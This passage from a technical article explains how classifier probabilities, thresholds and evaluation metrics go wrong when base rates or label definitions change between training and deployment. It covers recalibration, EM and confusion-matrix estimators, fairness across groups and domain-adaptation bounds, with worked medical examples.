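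Ferrer also recommends dividing the expected cost by the cost of the best fixed decision, here either flagging everyone or flagging nobody, whichever costs less. A result above 1 means users would be better off ignoring the classifier. At a base rate of 50%, the invented classifier scores 1.9, because misses have such a high cost that flagging everyone would cost about half as much. At 2% it scores 0.74, so it is worth using. Lowering the threshold would make it worth using at 50% too.

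F1 has no such adjustment. Ferrer warns against comparing F1 between datasets with different base rates, since the base rate affects the weight given to each kind of error. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows how a fixed threshold can mislead. Models that drew on a language model's background knowledge appeared to beat ordinary ones at predicting diabetes and heart disease. With a threshold of 0.5, all eight comparisons showed a significant gain in F1. But the share of positives in the diabetes data rose from 21.2% in training to 49.5% in testing, so 0.5 was too high for the ordinary model's uncorrected scores. When every model used a threshold tuned on source data, none of the eight gains remained significant.

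Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, apply the same idea to individual test cases. They weight each positive in the source test set by b′/b and each negative by (1 − b′)/(1 − b). If the base rate falls from 50% to 2%, these weights are 0.04 and 1.96. The weighted cases then give the accuracy or cost to expect in the target regime, provided the threshold has also been corrected.

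If the new base rate is uncertain, a hospital can set a lower and an upper limit and average the results across that range. Flores and colleagues space the base rates evenly in log-odds. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, this puts about half of the weight on base rates below 1 in 1,000. Spacing them evenly in percentages would put about 90% of the weight on base rates above 1 in 1,000.

### Thirty medical image tasks

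Recent work on this problem in medicine starts from a study by Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained neural networks on 30 public classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans, microscope images and retinal photographs. The development test sets had equal numbers of each class. To imitate deployment, the team drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest.

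They propose a workflow with five steps:

1. Estimate the base rates in the target regime, and confirm that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the other way round.
2. Recalibrate the model for those base rates.
3. Evaluate it by expected cost, computed with the new base rates.
4. Derive the decision rule from the costs.
5. Validate the result on real data from the new setting.

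The second step repairs calibration and corrects for the base rate at the same time. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the model's log-odds by a single number to make its scores more or less extreme. This cannot correct for a new base rate, because a score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero and would stay at 0.50 after the division, even if only 2% of cases were positive. Godau and colleagues therefore also add a constant for each class, and fit these constants on development data weighted to match the new base rates.

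Recalibration kept the calibration error close to zero over the whole range of imbalance, while the error of the other methods generally grew. Weighting all errors equally, it reduced the expected number of errors by about a quarter on average compared with leaving the model alone. The benefit persisted with random errors added to the base rates, which is reassuring because a hospital will rarely know the exact figure.

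Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the deployment data because, as the arithmetic above shows, the best raw threshold for a given set of costs depends on the base rate. Performance figures did not carry over either. Without recalibration, F1 differed by up to 0.46 between development and deployment data, and accuracy by up to 0.18. With recalibration, the largest gap in accuracy grew to 0.41, probably because scores adjusted for rare classes do badly on a balanced test set. Expected cost calculated with the new base rates remained a reliable estimate.

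Few researchers seem to make these adjustments. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

The study is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence of how often they hold, because the team created the shifts by choosing how many images of each class to include, so the images within a class could not change. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), an extended journal version, adds a way to estimate the base rates from data.

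### Cancer detection at one positive in a hundred

An imbalance of 10 to 1 is mild for screening. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, the RARE25 challenge, in which eleven teams built systems to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The training set contained 158 positive images out of 3,095. The test set had 3,232 out of 26,408, or about 12%, and the organisers also resampled it to one positive per 100 negatives to represent routine practice.

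The ranking used each team's precision at the threshold where its system caught 90% of the positives. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920 and a precision of 32.0% on the full test set. With 100 negatives for every positive, its median precision was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each cancer image found.

The prior-odds formula predicts nearly all of this fall in precision. A precision of 32% corresponds to odds of 0.47, and the prior odds in the full test set were 3,232/23,176, or 0.139, so a flag multiplied the odds by about 3.4. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same multiplier gives a precision of 3.3%. Anyone with the full results could have anticipated the problem without running the second test.

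Only two teams explicitly calibrated their finished systems, including the winner, a team from the German Cancer Research Center that used the recalibration method of Godau and colleagues. But calibration could not have raised the winner's precision at 90% sensitivity, because a correction that preserves the order of the images flags the same ones at a given sensitivity. At that threshold, the winning system flagged about 27% of healthy images. To reach 50% precision with 100 healthy images for every diseased one, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the healthy ones, which requires a better model or accepting lower sensitivity.

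The challenge also shows how a drop in AUROC can reveal a problem other than a changed base rate. The University of Tokyo's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set. A change in the base rate alone would have left AUROC about the same. The images must have differed in some other way, or the model had learned features peculiar to its training data. A prior-odds correction would not have solved either problem. The team attributed the drop to differences in imaging conditions and between hospitals.

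### Base rates that shift differently by group

A single correction for a whole population can be wrong for every group in it. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, both had a base rate of 10% when a model was trained. The rate in A then rises to 30% and the rate in B stays the same, so the overall rate is 20%. For a person with a raw score of 0.30, a correction based on the overall rate gives a probability of 49%. The correct probability is 62% for someone in A and 30% for someone in B.

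In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study base rates that change by group. They assume that, within each group, the features of positives and of negatives are distributed as before. The scores can then be corrected by applying the prior-odds correction to each group separately, using that group's old and new base rates.

The effect on fairness depends on the definition of fairness. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same sensitivity and the same specificity. Since neither depends on the base rate, a system that meets this standard in the source regime still meets it in the target regime. Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group, and predictive parity requires a flag to have the same precision in each. Both can fail after the shift. If the invented system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity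 of 90% in both groups, the results are:

| | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups before | 17% | 47% |
| Group A after | 31% | 77% |
| Group B after | 17% | 47% |

The share flagged changes linearly with the base rate, with a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1. The slope here is 0.7, so a 20-point rise in the base rate adds 14 points to the share flagged. Asiaee and Aryan use this to prove that a useful classifier with fixed thresholds cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after a shift unless the groups' base rates change in one particular ratio. If the slope is the same for both groups, their base rates must change by the same number of points.

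An organisation that has to maintain demographic parity can choose new thresholds for each group. On census data resampled to create a shift, this reduced the gap between groups in the share flagged from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. On artificial data, closing the same kind of gap increased the difference in error rates between the groups from about 3 points to 15. Calculation alone cannot determine whether to equalise the share flagged or the error rates. In the artificial-data experiment, the new thresholds accounted for most of the reduction in the flagging gap. Setting them on uncorrected scores left a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 on corrected scores.

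Different base rates also make it harder to compare a model's accuracy between groups. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in intensive care for African American and white patients. They attributed the observed difference in accuracy entirely to the groups' different death rates. When they compared the groups at equal base rates, the model performed consistently worse for African American patients. These patients made up only about 10% of the public dataset, and about 10% of all patients died, so Flores and colleagues considered the sample too small to support a general conclusion.

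## Estimating the new base rate without labels

The prior-odds correction needs the target base rate, which is often unknown. If the label rule is unchanged and the cases within each class look the same as before, a user can estimate the rate from the model's outputs on unlabelled target cases. The number of flagged cases can't be used directly, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed positives. One family of estimators corrects this count using the model's known error rates, and another uses its predicted probabilities. Both still need labelled cases from the source regime, the first to measure the error rates and the second to check the calibration.

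### Inverting the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records how often a model assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. With two classes it comes down to the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives that the model flags (1 − specificity). If b′ is the target base rate, then in the target regime

flag rate = sensitivity × b′ + false-positive rate × (1 − b′).

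A base-rate shift leaves the sensitivity and the false-positive rate unchanged, so labelled source cases can supply both. The flag rate comes from the unlabelled target cases. Solving for the base rate gives

b′ = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and flags 14% of target cases. The estimated base rate is (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5%.

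If the false-positive rate is really 12%, the estimate becomes 2/78, or about 2.6%, so a two-point error roughly halves it. An error that size is easy to make, because a false-positive rate measured on 500 negatives has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. The sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would only rise to 5.7%. At a base rate of 5%, false alarms account for 9.5 of the 14 points in the flag rate, so the result depends mostly on how well the team knows the false-positive rate.

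The estimate can also be negative. A flag rate of 9% would give −1.25%, and the usual remedy is to replace it with zero. When the model is weak, the denominator is small and magnifies errors. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%, each one-point error in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

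The method also works with any number of classes. Saerens and colleagues described that version in 2002 as the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues later popularised it under the name "black-box shift estimation". Each class gives one equation, in which the share of target cases that the model assigns to that class is a weighted sum of the unknown class frequencies. Solving the equations together means inverting the confusion matrix. The method has three requirements:

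- The cases within each class look the same in both regimes.
- Every class in the target regime also occurs in the source data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate.

The estimate can work even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix includes the model's mistakes. In the pneumonia example, suppose the August model has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If it flags 5% of patients in January, the estimated share with pneumonia is (5 − 0.05)/(60 − 0.05), or 8.3%. This agrees with the suspicion that the true share was above 5%. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true rate as both samples grow. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

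### Correcting and averaging in turn

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It applies expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the target labels.

1. Take the source base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct the score of every target case for the current guess, using the prior-odds formula.
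3. Average the corrected scores. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The third step makes sense because calibrated probabilities average to the share of positives. For example, suppose the invented model was trained on data with a 50% base rate and returns only two scores, 0.90 for flagged cases and 0.10 for the rest. It again flags 14% of target cases.

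| Round | Guess at the start | Flagged cases corrected to | Other cases corrected to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.900 | 0.100 | 21.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 0.708 | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 0.560 | 0.015 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 0.341 | 0.006 | 5.3% |
| Limit | 5.0% | 0.321 | 0.006 | 5.0% |

The procedure settles at 5%, the same answer as before, and also corrects the scores. This is the base rate that makes the observed inputs most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a value that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that it cannot, because the function EM maximises is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

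Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on their artificial data, using networks trained on equally common classes. When the true base rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, while the confusion matrix estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. The comparison may favour EM, because the team measured the networks' error rates on the training cases, where networks usually make fewer mistakes than on new ones. If the false-positive rate is understated, the confusion matrix overestimates low base rates.

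Errors in the estimated base rate did little harm to the decisions. At a true base rate of 10%, accuracy was 93.6% after EM and 93.1% after the confusion-matrix correction, close to the 94.0% that the true rate gave. Cutting the target sample from 1,000 cases to 100 also made little difference, but having less training data did more harm.

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend testing for one first. Their test compares how probable the target inputs are under the old base rate and under the estimated one. In samples of 1,000 cases, it detected every change, including one from 50% to 40%, and it raised no false alarms in ten samples where the rate had stayed at 50%.

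### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats the model's scores as correct probabilities. Suppose the invented model still flags the same cases but is overconfident, reporting 0.95 and 0.05 where 0.90 and 0.10 would be right. EM then in effect uses a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it estimates (14 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 10%, twice the true value. If the model is underconfident and reports 0.80 and 0.20, the same formula gives a negative number and EM's estimate goes to zero. The confusion-matrix method would still estimate 5% in both cases, because it uses measured error rates.

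*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) derives the error in the estimated base rate for a classifier that outputs only two scores, when both classes are equally common in the source data. The error is proportional to the calibration error and to the distance between the new base rate and the source rate of 50%. A miscalibrated model may therefore look fine when checked without any shift, then give poor estimates when the base rate changes.

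EM has the advantage over confusion-matrix inversion when scores are calibrated. Basic inversion counts scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same flag, although the second is much stronger evidence. Garg and colleagues attribute inversion's larger errors to this loss of information. In their experiments, the mean squared error of calibrated EM was between a half and a tenth that of inversion, depending on the size of the shift. The invented model has only two scores, so inversion loses no information and the methods agree. Neither method works if the model fails to separate the classes, because calibrated EM also needs an invertible confusion matrix.

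The kind of calibration also matters. Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, a network's average predictions often still differed from the true class frequencies. They got the best results by adding a constant for each class, much as Godau and colleagues do for medical images. With this calibration, EM outperformed confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images.

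Alexandari and colleagues also changed the source base rate that EM uses. Suppose 20% of source cases are positive but the model's scores average 30%. If EM starts from 20%, the first round of averaging gives 30% even when nothing has shifted, and EM moves away from the right answer. They therefore use the model's average prediction on held-out source cases as the source rate, and prove that this is the only choice for which EM finds no shift when there is none.

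*ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) presents an estimator designed to avoid the separate calibration step, partly because different calibration methods can lead to different estimates. It chooses class weights so that a set of averages over the reweighted source cases matches the same averages over the target cases. This only requires solving linear equations, and the estimator was competitive with calibrated EM in accuracy while needing less computation.

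### Following a changing base rate

A system can recompute any of these estimates daily or weekly. If it has to react sooner, it can update the estimate after each case, but the faster the estimate responds to change, the noisier it is. Suppose the invented model keeps a running flag rate that gives each new case a weight of 1/100 and the previous average the rest. Half of a sudden change shows up after 69 cases, but the base-rate estimate is typically off by about three percentage points even when nothing is changing. With a weight of 1/1,000, the typical error falls to about one point, but half of the change takes 693 cases to show up.

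Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, find the same kind of trade-off in an online version of EM. Ordinary EM goes through the whole batch in every round. The online version updates the estimate with each new case, so the computation per update depends on the number of classes, not the number of cases. They also add a prior distribution over the class frequencies and adjust it as data arrive. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, their batch version's estimates on two large image collections were up to 40% closer to the true frequencies than those of earlier methods, and their online version's estimates were up to 12% closer.

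Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, also go case by case, but from most to least confident. Their method first counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases. For each remaining case, it corrects the score for the class frequencies counted so far and adds the resulting label to the count. A final pass relabels every case. The method needs only the most probable label to be right, a weaker requirement than full calibration. It consistently beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs.

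The method relies on the classifier being confident and correct, as classifiers for those images usually are. On the invented model, it would estimate a base rate of about 14%, the same as the raw flag rate. At that base rate, a flagged case still has a 59% chance of being positive, so the method would count every flag as a positive. EM or the confusion matrix is safer for screening problems where most flags are false alarms.

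### Typed decision models

All of these methods assume that the model has a source base rate. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each option a user supplies and generate no text, have no source base rate for the user's task. Iqbal and colleagues tested three of these models: Jev, a hosted model released in September 2026, and two open models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. They compared them with the language models that the two open models are built on and with classifiers trained for each task.

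Two of the five datasets contained requests to digital assistants, and the others covered financial news, hateful posts and types of question. To simulate a shift, the team drew new class frequencies at random around those in the training data, then resampled the test cases to match. The main tests used 50 sets of frequencies, and a later check used 2,000. Moderate shifts did little damage on average. Jev's calibration error grew by at most one point more than that of DeBERTa, a text classifier the team had fine-tuned on each task. But individual shifts could do much more damage, and one raised the error rate among Jev's accepted answers on hateful posts by 22 points at a fixed confidence threshold.

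When the source base rate is missing, Iqbal and colleagues replace it with the average prediction, which they call the "implicit prior" and which can be computed without labels. On financial news, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. EM with this prior still reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hateful posts, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets.

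Using the true source frequencies instead of the implicit prior made results worse, which is consistent with Alexandari and colleagues' argument. In a larger set of simulated shifts on financial news, Jev's average calibration error was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 17.2 with the true one. With the true prior, EM treats the model's bias towards certain labels as a change in class frequencies.

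Recalibrating the model first helped far more. The team fitted a constant for each class and a temperature to labelled development data from before the shift, then ran EM.

| Calibration error of Jev under shift | Financial news | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.7 | 27.1 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| Correction with the true target frequencies | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| Labelled recalibration, then EM | 3.8 | 7.1 |

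The third row shows that even perfect knowledge of the new base rates would have left most of the error on hateful posts, because most of it came from Jev's poor calibration. The recalibration used 775 labelled sentences and 1,921 labelled posts, all from the source regime, so a team with old labels could recalibrate without labelling any target cases. EM also cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, and Jev gave the correct answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset.

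Labels can also be used to train a replacement model. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a model needed in training before its F1, averaged over the classes, was clearly above Jev's. They tested DeBERTa and a small adapter added to Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model.

| Task | Classes | Labels for DeBERTa | Labels for the Qwen adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 3 | 100–250 | at most 100 |
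| Financial news | 3 | 250–500 | at most 100 |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| General assistant requests | 150 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

The ranges reflect the sizes the team tried. Tasks with more classes needed more labels, perhaps because each class then gets fewer examples. But Jev was also already much better at the assistant requests, which left less room to improve. These budgets leave out the development labels the team used to choose settings. When it took those labels from the budget, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but the adapter only matched Jev on the 150-class task.

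The assistant tasks were easier than they sound because each request came with a list of about 20 options that always included the right one. The simulated shifts also favoured EM, because resampling cannot change what the cases within a class look like.

### Surveys, registries and small audits

A registry, such as a national list of cancer diagnoses, is often the best source for a rare outcome because it may cover millions of people. But it may be a year or more out of date, and it describes the general population. A disease that affects 2% of a region's adults may affect 10% of the patients referred to a clinic, and the second figure is the right base rate for the clinic's model. A survey has the same problem, as well as bias from people who don't answer, but it is most useful for outcomes that no institution records, such as undiagnosed depression. Both sources also have their own label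 definitions, which someone has to compare with the model's.

A random audit, in which reviewers label a sample of target cases, measures the base rate in the target population under the new label definition. It can also require fewer labels than expected. Suppose the hypothetical model scores 10,000 target cases and the team knows its false-positive rate from 1,000 source negatives. The confusion-matrix estimate of 5% then has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the false-positive rate, so scoring more target cases would barely reduce the error. Labelling 400 random target cases gives a standard error of 1.1 points, without assuming that the positives and negatives look the same as before.

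The audit is therefore usually the better choice when the base rate is stable for months. It works less well for very rare outcomes. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 400 has a 13% chance of containing no positives. Using the confusion matrix is no better, because a one-percentage-point error in the false-positive rate is twice the base rate. It is preferable to use a registry, or a larger audit that samples high-scoring cases more heavily and weights the results accordingly.

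The label-free estimators are most useful when the base rate changes faster than labels arrive, as in an epidemic or a sudden wave of spam. A sensible arrangement is to audit every few months and use EM or the confusion matrix in between. Saerens and colleagues note that EM can start from an outside estimate, though this only saves rounds, since EM ends at the same answer. The audit is more useful as a check on the estimator than as a starting point for EM. If the audit gives 5% and the estimator gives 12%, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, the model's error rates or calibration have changed, or the label rule has.

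## Why the corrections fail when the label rule changes too

The prior-odds formula and the label-free estimators both rely on how positives and negatives looked in the source data. A new definition changes which cases belong to each group, so the old error rates and scores describe the wrong groups. An invented example with three kinds of case shows where each of these numbers is wrong.

### Three levels of severity

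A hospital uses a model to flag patients for a condition that can be absent, mild or severe. Doctors used to record a positive label only for severe cases, but a new guideline also counts mild ones. The hospital wants to reuse the model in a region where the condition is more common.

| | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Share of target patients | 60% | 30% | 10% |
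| Share the model flags, in both regimes | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| Old label | negative | negative | positive |
| New label | negative | positive | positive |

In the source regime, the model has a sensitivity of 90%. Patients with no condition and patients with a mild one both count as negatives, so the false-positive rate is

(80 × 5% + 15 × 40%) / 95 = 10.5%.

In the target regime, the model flags 60% × 5% + 30% × 40% + 10% × 90% = 24% of patients. Inverting the confusion matrix then gives a base rate of

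(24 − 10.5) / (90 − 10.5) = 17%.

The true base rate is 10% under the old label and 40% under the new one, so the estimate is wrong under both. It is too high for the old label because the formula counts extra false positives as severe cases. These come from an input shift. Mild cases are a third of the target negatives but less than a sixth of the source negatives, which raises the false-positive rate to 16.7%. The estimate is too low for the new label because mild cases are now positives, and the model flags fewer than the 90% of positives that the formula assumes.

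The model still flags 40% of mild cases and 90% of the other positives, but three quarters of the positives under the new label are mild, so its sensitivity drops sharply to ¾ × 40% + ¼ × 90% = 52.5%. Its precision rises from 31% to 87.5% because flagged mild cases now count as correct. Staff who review only flagged patients would see far fewer false alarms and might conclude that the model had improved, although it now misses nearly half of the positives.

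Correcting the scores doesn't help much either. This model has only two scores, one for flagged patients and one for everyone else.

| | Flagged patients | Other patients | Average over target patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 31.0% | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| Corrected to the estimated base rate of 17% | 63.6% | 2.2% | 17.0% |
| Corrected to the true base rate of 40% | 85.1% | 6.9% | 25.7% |
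| True share of positives under the new label | 87.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Even with the true base rate, the corrected scores average only 25.7%, although 40% of patients are positive. Suppose a miss is again as bad as nine false alarms, so the threshold for follow-up is 10%. The hospital should then follow up every patient, because even unflagged patients have a 25% chance of being positive. With either correction, it would leave 76% of them without follow-up.

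The estimate is correct again if the hospital relabels its source archive under the new rule. The source sensitivity becomes 52.5% and the false-positive rate 5%, so the estimated base rate is (24 − 5)/(52.5 − 5) = 40%. This works because the example has three mild cases for each severe one in both regimes, which makes the change a pure base-rate shift under the new label. If the ratio had changed, the estimate would be wrong even after relabelling.

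### Changing only the definition

Suppose the hospital stays in the source region, where the mix is still 80/15/5, and only the guideline changes. The model still flags 14.5% of patients, so the estimated base rate is (14.5 − 10.5)/(90 − 10.5) = 5%, but the true base rate has risen to 20%. As shown earlier, no test on unlabelled cases can detect a pure rule change like this one.

Checking overall accuracy on new labels would reveal the change but make it look minor, because the error rate rises only from 10.5% to 13.5%. False alarms fall from 10% of patients to 4%, while missed positives rise from 0.5% of patients to 9.5%. If a miss is as harmful as nine false alarms, the expected harm per patient rises about sixfold, from the equivalent of 0.145 false alarms to 0.895.

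### The joint-error term

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies how to use labelled data from one regime to make predictions in another. Its best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David and colleagues, whose work Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) review in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

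The bound applies to every classifier in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers. Two classifiers from that class may disagree more often in one regime than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair. Estimating it requires inputs from both regimes but no labels. The joint-error term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves, and measuring it requires labels from both regimes. Redko and colleagues describe λ as a measure of the capacity to adapt, and warn that making the two sets of inputs more alike may not be enough if no classifier does well in both regimes.

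A changed definition puts a floor under λ. Suppose the inputs are distributed as before and each input has one correct label under each rule. Take any case in the disagreement set. The old and new labels differ, and a classifier gives only one answer, so it is wrong under exactly one of the rules. Adding up these errors over all such cases gives

source error + target error ≥ share of cases in the disagreement set.

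This is true of every classifier, including the best one, so λ is at least that share. At the hospital that stays in its own region, the two rules disagree on the 15% of patients with mild cases. A perfect detector of severe cases would have no error under the old rule and 15% under the new one. A perfect detector of mild and severe cases would have 15% error under the old rule and none under the new one. More training data cannot bring the total below 15%. The inequality still holds if the labels are partly random, but some of the disagreement is then noise.

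The condition that the inputs stay the same is necessary. If the model also received the date, it could treat mild cases as negative before the guideline changed and as positive afterwards, with no error in either period. λ would be zero, but the inputs would differ completely between the two periods, so the divergence could reach its maximum and the bound would be no more reassuring than before.

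Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound that replaces λ with a term that is easier to interpret. They average the difference between the old and new correct labels over source cases and again over target cases, and use the smaller of the two averages. With one correct label per input, this is the share of cases in the disagreement set, which a hospital can estimate by double labelling. The term is zero if the rule has not changed.

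For the hospital that moves to the new region, the disagreement set is 15% of source patients and 30% of target patients, so the term is 15%. The source error is 10.5%, and the divergence term can add as much as 20 points, which is the fall in the share of patients without the condition. The guaranteed maximum error could therefore be as high as 45.5%. The model's actual error is 22%, and even flagging nobody would give an error of 40%. Bounds like this are too loose to justify approving a particular model. They are useful for showing which quantities someone has to measure, and the disagreement set is the one that cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

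### What no method can recover without target labels

Suppose an analyst has the source archive and all the inputs from the target region, but hasn't been told about the guideline. The target labels could follow either rule. The inputs are the same under both, so any method that uses only these data gives the same estimate of the base rate. The true base rate is 10% under one rule and 40% under the other, so the estimate is off by at least 15 percentage points under one of them. Any classifier also gets each mild case wrong under one of the two rules. Since 30% of target patients are mild cases, its error rate is at least 15% under one of the rules.

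Even when the label rule stays the same, limited data and large differences between the source and target inputs can make adaptation fail. Redko and colleagues list five works that prove impossibility results for learners without target labels, and all five consider input shift.

Some assumptions make a change in p(x|y) recoverable. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) calls the problem ill-posed in general, but notes that earlier work solved it for cases where each class's inputs have only been moved or stretched. A new camera that makes every picture somewhat brighter might fit that description, but a broader label definition usually wouldn't. For example, if a blood marker is around 10 in severe cases and around 5 in mild ones, a definition broadened to include mild cases produces two clusters of positives, and moving or stretching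 the single old cluster can't turn it into two.

### Why making the regimes look alike can backfire

A popular family of methods is designed to remove the differences between regimes. One neural network converts the inputs into features, and a second predicts from those features which regime a case came from. Training pushes the first network to produce features that make the second fail but still support accurate prediction of source labels. If this succeeds, the features have the same distribution in both regimes, and researchers hope that a classifier built on them will work in both.

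Zhao and colleagues prove that this goal conflicts with accuracy when the base rates differ. In a two-class example, 5% of patients are positive in one regime and 40% in the other. A classifier that receives only the aligned features must flag the same share of patients in both. If it flags 5%, it misses positive cases that make up at least 35% of all patients in the second regime. If it flags 40%, at least 35% of patients in the first regime are false alarms. At any flag rate, the error rates in the two regimes add up to at least 35%, so a classifier with no error in the source regime has an error rate of at least 35% in the target regime.

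Their theorem covers features that are only partly aligned:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_features)²,

provided d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The first distance compares the base rates and the second compares the features. With base rates of 5% and 40% and perfectly aligned features, the theorem gives a minimum total error of 7%, much weaker than the 35% from counting flags. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes.

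This problem occurs even when the label definition stays the same. If only the base rate changes, from 5% to 10%, any classifier that uses perfectly aligned features has a total error of at least 5%. A new definition makes the problem worse when it widens the gap between the base rates.

Equal base rates do not prevent failure either. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. Half of the cases are positive in each regime, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the regimes, so that both sets run from 0 to 1. But the labels now conflict, because the source positives are in the upper half and the target positives are in the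 lower half. Every classifier on the aligned inputs gets each point wrong in exactly one regime, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an alignment method on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, each with different proportions of the ten digits. In four transfers between collections, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten training iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. A team that watched only source accuracy would have kept training after target accuracy had peaked.

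### Three broader assumptions

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow inputs and base rates to change together. They are candidates for the hospital's problem because both change there.

| Assumption | What stays the same, or how the change is limited |
|---|---|
| Generalized label shift | Some features z, computed from the input, look the same within each class: p(z given y) is unchanged |
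| Sparse joint shift | The label and a few features may change, but the other features look the same once those are known |
| Factorizable joint shift | The ratio of target to source frequency for each input and label is a product, u(x) × v(y) |

All three assumptions allow for nothing having changed. A pure rule change leaves the inputs as they were, so the assumptions cannot be used to detect it. The more interesting question is whether any of them helps when the case mix and the definition change together.

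Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose **generalized label shift** for cases where the raw inputs look different but some features may still have the same distribution within each class. For example, digits from two sources may still have matching outlines. If the assumption holds for the features a classifier uses and the confusion matrix is invertible, inverting the matrix gives the new class frequencies without target labels. They also prove that, under this assumption, the classifier's source and target error rates add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any source class.

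A constant z always satisfies the assumption but is useless for prediction. In the hospital example, any other z that satisfies it is equally useless, because it contains no information about severity. Patients with the same severity look alike in both regions, so the distribution of z at each severity level is the same in both. The old positives are all severe, and three quarters of the new ones are mild. For z to have the same distribution in old and new positives, it must have the same distribution in mild and severe cases. The old negatives include mild cases and the new negatives don't, so z must also have the same distribution in mild cases and in patients without the condition.

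Tachet des Combes and colleagues mention using separate feature extractors for the two regimes. That would solve the hospital's problem if one extractor picked out severe cases and the other picked out both mild and severe ones. But to build the second extractor, someone would need to know the new definition or have labels that follow it.

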